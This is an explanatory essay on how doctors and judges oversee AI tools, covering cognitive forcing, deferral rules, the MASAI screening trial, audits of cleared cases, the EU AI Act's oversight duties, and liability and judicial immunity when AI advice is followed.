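Software can prevent a doctor from skipping her own reading, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs in an online experiment with 199 people. One asked for the person's own answer before showing the AI system's, another made people wait for the system's answer, and the third showed it only on request. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. But the designs took more effort to use, and people gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced over-reliance the most.

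In a hospital, a doctor who has to type her own answer before seeing the tool's may soon learn to type "normal" and move on. Even a sincere first answer doesn't always protect her from the tool's mistakes. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, every physician answered first, and many still gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the system's wrong one. Requiring an answer first probably makes most sense where a wrong answer would do serious harm and the doctor has a good chance of catching it. Elsewhere it takes time she could spend on harder cases.

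### Sending each case to whoever is less likely to err

A deferral rule tries to save the doctor's time for cases where she can add something. To build one, a hospital uses past scans with known diagnoses to estimate how often the tool and the unaided doctor each go wrong on scans with particular features. For each new scan, the software compares the two estimates and sends the scan to the doctor if:

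(tool's chance of error − doctor's chance of error) × harm of an error > cost of the doctor's time

The invented figures below describe 1,000 head scans. As before, the tool is right on 90% of them and the doctor on 80%.

| | Scans | Tool's errors | Doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary scans** | 700 | 28 | 140 |
| **Patient moved** | 200 | 32 | 44 |
| **Patient had earlier surgery** | 100 | 40 | 16 |

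If the doctor decides only the scans of patients who have had surgery and the tool decides the rest, together they make 76 errors. Their accuracy is 92.4%, higher than either reaches alone, and the doctor reads only a tenth of the scans. She should read those scans as long as the harm of an error outweighs the time she takes to read about four scans.

The tool's uncertainty is not enough to decide which cases go to the doctor. On scans with movement, the tool errs 16% of the time and the doctor 22%, so sending these scans to her would add 12 errors. A rule based only on the tool's confidence might still send them to her, because the tool errs on them four times as often as on ordinary scans.

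Developers can also train a model with the division of labour in mind. Everett and colleagues describe work by Wilder and colleagues (2020), who trained a model to find breast cancer in lymph nodes. The training aimed to make the model most accurate where pathologists are weakest, and to teach it when to leave a case to pathologists.

A rule for which scans the doctor reads can become outdated when there is a new scanner, a software update, or a change in the doctor's own error rate. She may get better at post-surgical scans because she sees so many, and worse at the ordinary ones she no longer reads.

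### What MASAI found

MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, tested a cautious form of routing in which a radiologist still read every mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms went to a single reader. That means roughly 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a 45% reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a similar fall in workload of 44%.

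| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| **Interval cancers, per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the other figures from Gommers and colleagues. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported screening might have reduced interval cancers by 35% or increased them by 18%. It counted as no worse because the 18% increase was just below the trial's limit of 20%.

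Interval cancers count as missed in this measure of sensitivity, so sensitivity can rise either because screening finds more cancers or because fewer appear afterwards. If AI-supported screening had reduced interval cancers to 1.55 per 1,000 women but still found only 5.0 cancers per 1,000, its sensitivity would have been about 76%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers. AI-supported screening found roughly 70 more cancers than standard reading in groups of about 53,000 women, but Lund University counts only 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93.

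Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced years later, and others might never have caused harm. The European position paper says a real benefit is more likely, because most of them were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, but two years of follow-up is too short to be sure.

The trial also can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks and scores that the radiologists saw as they read. The marks may have helped them find more cancers while the routing saved them time. Still, the result is good evidence that a screening programme can drop the second reader for most women if it gives the remaining reader this kind of help. It is much weaker evidence for dropping both readers, since every woman in the trial had at least one.

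### Errors in cases that nobody reads

If software cleared some mammograms with no human reader, radiologists could give the others more attention. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 60 have cancer, and a radiologist who reads every mammogram finds 45 of the cancers. The software clears the 6,000 mammograms with the lowest scores, which contain three of the cancers. Among the other 4,000, the rate of cancer is more than twice as high, and she has more time for each one. To do as well overall, she now has to find 79% of the cancers in the mammograms she reads, up from 75%, which seems achievable.

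But if the cleared mammograms contain 12 cancers instead of three, she has to find 94% of the rest. The daily work looks almost the same in both situations, because nobody reads the cleared mammograms, which would reveal the difference. The cancers may be discovered when the women develop symptoms, but that can take years.

A random audit gives an earlier warning. The hospital randomly picks some of the cases the software cleared and has a doctor read them in full. It should mix them into her ordinary queue without telling her which ones they are, because she might otherwise search them less carefully. The choice has to be random because doctors would tend to pick cases that already look doubtful and miss the errors that look like routine results.

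An audit reveals more when errors are common. If the radiologist reads 600 of the 6,000 cleared mammograms and finds 75% of the cancers in them, she has a 39% chance of finding none even if the full group contains 12. If it contains three, the chance is 79%, so one clean annual audit is weak evidence of which number is closer to the truth. After five years of such audits, she would expect to have found four or five cancers if there were 12 each year, and about one if there were three. By contrast, if an LLM makes a serious error in 2% of routine letters, a single sample of 300 will contain about six.

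The hospital can improve the audit by sampling more heavily where it expects errors. For example, the radiologist could read half of the 1,000 cleared mammograms with scores just below the cut-off and 2% of the other 5,000, which is again 600 in total. To estimate the number of missed cancers, the hospital would count each one she finds in the first group as two and each one in the second as 50. If eight of the 12 cancers were near the cut-off, she would expect to find about three instead of one. The hospital still needs the second group, because any errors the software was confident about would be there. But with only 100 of those mammograms in the sample, that part of the estimate will be very rough.

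Audits also keep a deferral rule up to date, since they show how well the doctor performs on cases she would normally never see. For the same reason, a hospital could keep hiding the tool's answer on a small random share of scans, as the Dane County trial withheld the risk score in half of its cases. Wu and colleagues expect more doctors to oversee and audit AI systems instead of reviewing every output, because case-by-case review cannot keep up with the volume. Audits would then be the main form of supervision, so the hospital would have to set aside time for them.

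A court that let an instrument release low-risk defendants without a hearing could audit those releases. A judge would hear a small random sample of the cases in full before seeing the scores, and might find that the formula left out a threat to a witness. The court could also count how many of the released defendants later missed a hearing. If the instrument instead sent people to jail without a hearing, the selective labels problem would remain unless the judge released some of them.

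## Time, authority and liability

A radiologist who audits a screening tool may find three cancers it missed, but the tool will keep missing cancers unless somebody with the power to restrict it acts on her findings. A doctor who doubts the tool's answer on one scan needs a few minutes to check it and the authority to reject it. Whether supervisors have that time and authority depends on how hospitals and courts organise the work, and on who is held responsible for mistakes.

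### Four conditions for an effective supervisor

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. She needs epistemic access, or enough knowledge to see that something is going wrong and what would prevent it. She needs enough self-control to decide on an action and carry it out. She also needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while taking proper account of other people's interests.

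All four conditions can fail on a single night shift. Suppose the head-scan tool also sets the order in which the emergency doctor sees the scans, and it has put a patient with a bleed last. She can correct the diagnosis when she reaches him, but she has no power over the three hours he has already waited. With half a minute per scan, she can't compare the tool's answer with a patient's earlier images, so she lacks the knowledge to check it. Ten hours into the shift, her attention wanders even when she tries to concentrate. And if the hospital judges her by how fast she clears the queue, she will want the tool to be right. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance as one of the things that undermine oversight.

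A judge has more formal power than the doctor, since she can reject any score or draft. Sterz and colleagues distinguish real but unattractive options from "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference. A judge who can reject a draft ruling, but would have to stay up writing another, has a real option that she will seldom use. If software decides which defendants get a hearing, her power to reject its scores doesn't help those who never reach her. She lacks knowledge if nobody has told her which facts go into the score, and she may lack self-control by the fortieth hearing of the day. Her intentions can also change. Judges facing a competitive election, for example, became more willing to follow recommendations to detain.

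A measure that strengthens one condition can weaken another. People who have to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but Sterz and colleagues note that someone who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand because she fears she can't justify rejecting it. Requiring approval doesn't always deter overrides. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County departed from faulty scores even when they needed a superior's approval, although they had other information to support their decisions.

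Boredom is another problem. Sterz and colleagues warn that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, one approach participants liked was to concentrate on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Choosing answers this way may keep a supervisor motivated, but it is a poor way to find errors.

Sterz and colleagues reached their conditions by argument and do not say how much of each is enough. A hospital can still use the conditions as a checklist. For example, a course on the dangers of automation bias will not make its doctors' supervision effective if they have no time to look at the evidence.

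### Errors that no single case reveals

Even a supervisor who meets all four conditions sees only her own cases. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into three layers, which the table shows for the head-scan tool.

| | Who does it | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time** | The radiologist reading the scan | One output and one patient | Reject the output, look again, ask for a second opinion |
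| **Systemic** | Senior radiologists, safety staff, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Retrain the tool, limit it to certain patients, suspend it |
| **Compliance** | Compliance officers and regulators | Audits, reports of harm, use outside the tool's approval | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

Some errors show up only across many cases. Suppose a court's risk assessment tool gives defendants from one district a 30% risk of rearrest, when the true figure is 20%. A single case can't reveal the error, because either outcome is consistent with a 30% risk. A judge who releases 20 of these defendants should see about four rearrests instead of the predicted six, but she has a one-in-five chance of seeing six or more. Someone who reviews 1,000 such releases will find about 200 rearrests instead of 300, a gap far too large to be chance.

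The same goes for a tool that misses more bleeds in one group of patients, or one that slowly gets worse. It also applies to wasted time. A false alert may take up only two minutes of a radiologist's time, which hardly seems worth reporting, but 240 of them a week take up a full working day in her department.

People who look only at totals can miss a new weakness when the average stays steady. And if an LLM recommends ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin and her doctor quietly corrects the reply, the safety team won't hear of the error unless the doctor reports it. The layers of supervision therefore depend on doctors having a quick way to report what they notice.

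Adding overseers can also make each of them less careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two officially appointed overseers would each leave the job to the other. They worked through four examples, including medical diagnosis, but did not test whether using the framework to organise oversight reduces harm.

### What the EU AI Act will require

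The EU AI Act will turn several of these ideas into legal duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as helping judges interpret facts and law, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

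As amended, Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

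Sterz and colleagues studied the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024 and found that these duties cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well. The article barely addresses intentions and doesn't mention the system's inputs. A nurse could therefore understand a sepsis score but not know that it is unreliable without a blood count, although the hospital may learn this from the supplier's instructions under Article 13.

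The duty concerning automation bias is probably the weakest. In the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, even trained physicians did worse when an LLM's advice contained errors. Article 14 is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. It requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification, but not a diagnosis or a bail score, before anyone acts on it. The law can make exceptions to this rule for policing, migration and border control.

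Article 26 covers the deployer, here the hospital or court that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them as needed. Deployers must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. They must keep its automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be much too short for breast screening, because an interval cancer can appear up to two years after the scan.

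Neither article mentions time. A hospital could appoint a trained radiologist with full authority to reject the tool's answers, then give her 200 scans to check in a morning. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether "necessary support" includes enough time to do the job. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies often assume an organisational chart is enough to prove oversight. A hospital would have better evidence if it recorded how long its doctors spend on each output and what share of known errors they catch.

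### Judges as overseers

A court could try to satisfy Article 26 by making each judge responsible for overseeing the systems she uses. In *Judges-in-the-loop*, Banks (2026) examines the duties, skills, motivations and biases that judges would bring to this role, and concludes that the task is too big for them alone and that courts should involve them in oversight in a different way. The example of the miscalibrated score supports this conclusion, because a judge who is excellent at weighing evidence may still have no way to discover that an instrument overstates the risk for a whole district.

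In October 2026, the judiciary of England and Wales published a position statement from Sir Colin Birss, its lead judge for AI. Under the statement, as quoted by Legal Cheek, AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case" or displace a judge's reasoning. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and "remains fully accountable". A central steering group will oversee the development, testing and use of AI tools and hear concerns about them. The statement follows the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which required any use of AI to be consistent with the duty to protect the integrity of justice.

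Birss has described uses that fit these rules well. In 2023 he included a passage by ChatGPT in a judgment, on a point where he already knew the answer and could tell whether ChatGPT's was acceptable. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that he now finishes a judgment before using the judiciary's secure chatbot to check it for inconsistencies. Judges also use AI to anonymise judgments. According to the New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026), the judge writes the judgment as usual, the tool suggests changes, and the judge decides whether to use them.

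The tool's suggestions are unlikely to anchor the judge's decision, because the judge has already made it. But if the tool fails to suggest removing the name of a child's school, the judge may also miss it, for the same reason that radiologists miss cancers that their software hasn't marked.

The duty to verify every output is harder to meet for transcription, which the judiciary has also tried. To check the full transcript of a five-hour hearing, a judge would have to listen for about five hours. She will probably check only the passages that matter to her decision, which is sensible but leaves her accountable for passages that nobody has checked.

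### The case against relying on a human check

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that governments were asking supervisors to do something they could not do. He wrote that the vast majority of the research suggested that people could not reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. He also argued that policies that assume people can do this cause harm by creating a false sense of security and making the vendors and policymakers behind a flawed system less accountable.

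A hospital may adopt a flawed AI tool because it overestimates how many errors its doctors will catch. Suppose it will accept no more than 30 wrong answers per 1,000 scans. A tool makes 100, but managers buy it because they expect doctors to catch 80, leaving 20. The doctors catch only 40, so 60 errors remain. Their checks make the tool safer, but the hospital would not have bought it if managers had known how many errors the doctors would miss.

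When one of those 60 errors harms a patient, the blame may fall on the doctor who accepted it. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and in her account the person closest to a failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Gaube and colleagues cite her work when they warn that overseers can become scapegoats.

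The US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in *The BMJ*, argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already at the limits of their time and attention. Regulators treat AI that reads scans as a medical device, but hospitals often develop their own risk scores without regulation, and many doctors use general-purpose LLMs. The doctor may be the only real check on these risk scores and LLMs.

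### What a person adds besides catching errors

Defenders of human review reply that it also lets a patient ask a doctor to explain a diagnosis, lets a defendant try to change a judge's mind, and gives both somebody to hold to account. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* compares two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI tool to plan treatment, one fully automatically and the other with doctors who review the plans. It cites a growing number of studies in which people felt more comfortable with an AI system if a person was involved. But if the doctors can't explain the tool's plans or have no authority to change them, patients will trust the second hospital more for no good reason.

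Supervisors who have no real choice may not feel responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied human oversight in an experiment where a drone crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. Overseeing a drone in an experiment is very different from treating patients, but the result suggests that a hospital can't make its doctors feel responsible just by putting their names on the reports.

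The Allegheny screeners resisted faulty scores, and the Dane County judge imposed less unnecessary bail than following the risk score would have produced. Green's claim that people can't provide reliable protection is therefore too strong if it means that their supervision never helps. Green's point about false security is stronger, because it requires only that organisations overestimate their supervisors. A hospital can avoid that mistake by judging a tool on the errors that remain after its own doctors have checked the output under normal working conditions.

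The argument about contestability is strongest in court, where a judge usually has to give reasons and the losing side can appeal. It is much weaker for a radiologist who approves hundreds of scans, since a patient with a wrong all-clear doesn't know there is anything to contest.

Accountability is fair only if the supervisor could have done better. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. By that test, even if she signed the report, a doctor with half a minute per scan is not to blame for missing a thin bleed, but the manager who set the pace may be. The hospital could keep most of what defenders of human review value by offering patients a full second reading from a doctor with the time and authority to change the result. It should not count hurried approvals as a safety measure unless it has tested them.

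### How liability pushes a doctor towards the tool

The law may hold a doctor liable whether or not the blame is fair. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid and sees what looks like a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output may lead to a needless biopsy. She can reject it, but then she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may face a claim for delaying cancer treatment if the tool was right.

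The earlier formula for when a doctor should order a second scan shows how such fears can affect her decision. Suppose the risk of a lawsuit makes a missed bleed three times as bad for her if the tool flagged it, and half as bad if the tool cleared the scan.

| | Cost to her of a missed bleed, in needless scans | She orders a second scan if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Considering only the patient** | 19 | 5% |
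| **After the tool flags a bleed** | 57 | 1.7% |
| **After the tool clears the scan** | 9.5 | 9.5% |

A doctor who is protecting herself will order a scan for a patient with a 2% chance of a bleed after an alarm, and send home one with an 8% chance after an all-clear. Both probabilities already take the tool's answer into account, so both decisions go against her own estimate of what is best for the patient. This raises her RAIR and lowers her RSR even though the tool hasn't misled her, so training her to spot its errors would not solve the problem.

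Mock jurors seem to treat agreement with an AI system as a defence. *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) describes two experiments by Michael Bruno of Penn State and colleagues that used the same invented malpractice case. In the first, jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if he had agreed with the AI system than if he had disagreed. Telling them how often the system made errors also affected their judgments.

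The later experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the way a radiologist uses an AI system affects how jurors judge him. The researchers randomly gave 282 people one of two versions of the case. In both, the system correctly flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist saw nothing wrong, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% of jurors decided that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care when he had read the scan only once, after the alert, compared with 53% when he had read it once before the alert and again afterwards. If the two groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point difference is about 11 to 33 points.

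The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the jurors must have been responding to his procedure. This gives hospitals a legal reason to have doctors read each scan before they see the tool's answer, but it is not evidence that doing so catches more bleeds. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first scored no higher than those who saw the assistant's answer first. A second reading also takes time, and slightly more than half of the jurors blamed the radiologist even when he had done one.

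Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists face growing pressure not to disagree with AI. However, the jurors read a hypothetical case without expert witnesses or cross-examination, and real juries may decide differently. The radiologist in this experiment was also wrong to reject the alert. Assessing her legal risk more fully would require testing the opposite case, in which she follows a false alarm and the patient is harmed by needless surgery.

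### A judge's immunity

Judges in the United States have much less reason to fear a lawsuit. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, T. Matthew Phillips sued Nevada state judge Mari Parlade over a ruling in his case. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes his claim that she "unlawfully delegated her official decision-making duties" by relying wholly on AI. A federal court dismissed the lawsuit on 12 August 2026 because judicial immunity protected her.

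Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* explains that immunity covers even mistaken or malicious rulings, but not non-judicial acts or acts completely outside a judge's jurisdiction. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied because a decision left entirely to AI was not the act of a judge. Federal judge Gloria Navarro replied that deciding a pending case is a normal part of a judge's work. She also found that Phillips had no legal support for his claim that using AI had put Parlade outside her jurisdiction. Yona's *No Can Sue* reports that Navarro dismissed the claim with prejudice, so Phillips, a lawyer who represented himself, cannot bring it again.

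Navarro decided only that the allegation, even if true, could not support this lawsuit. She did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, or whether the law or judicial ethics would allow a judge to hand a decision over to it. Eugene Volokh, the legal scholar who drew attention to the ruling, notes that litigants can still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint. An American judge who signs a faulty AI draft therefore probably does not risk damages, but does risk a reversal, or a reprimand like the one given to the California judge who had not checked the citations.

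A litigant has to suspect that a judge used AI before they can appeal or complain about it. An invented citation may reveal it, but a well-written ruling with real citations looks much the same whether the judge did the reasoning or left it to an LLM. In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when one of the listed high-risk systems makes or assists in a decision about them.
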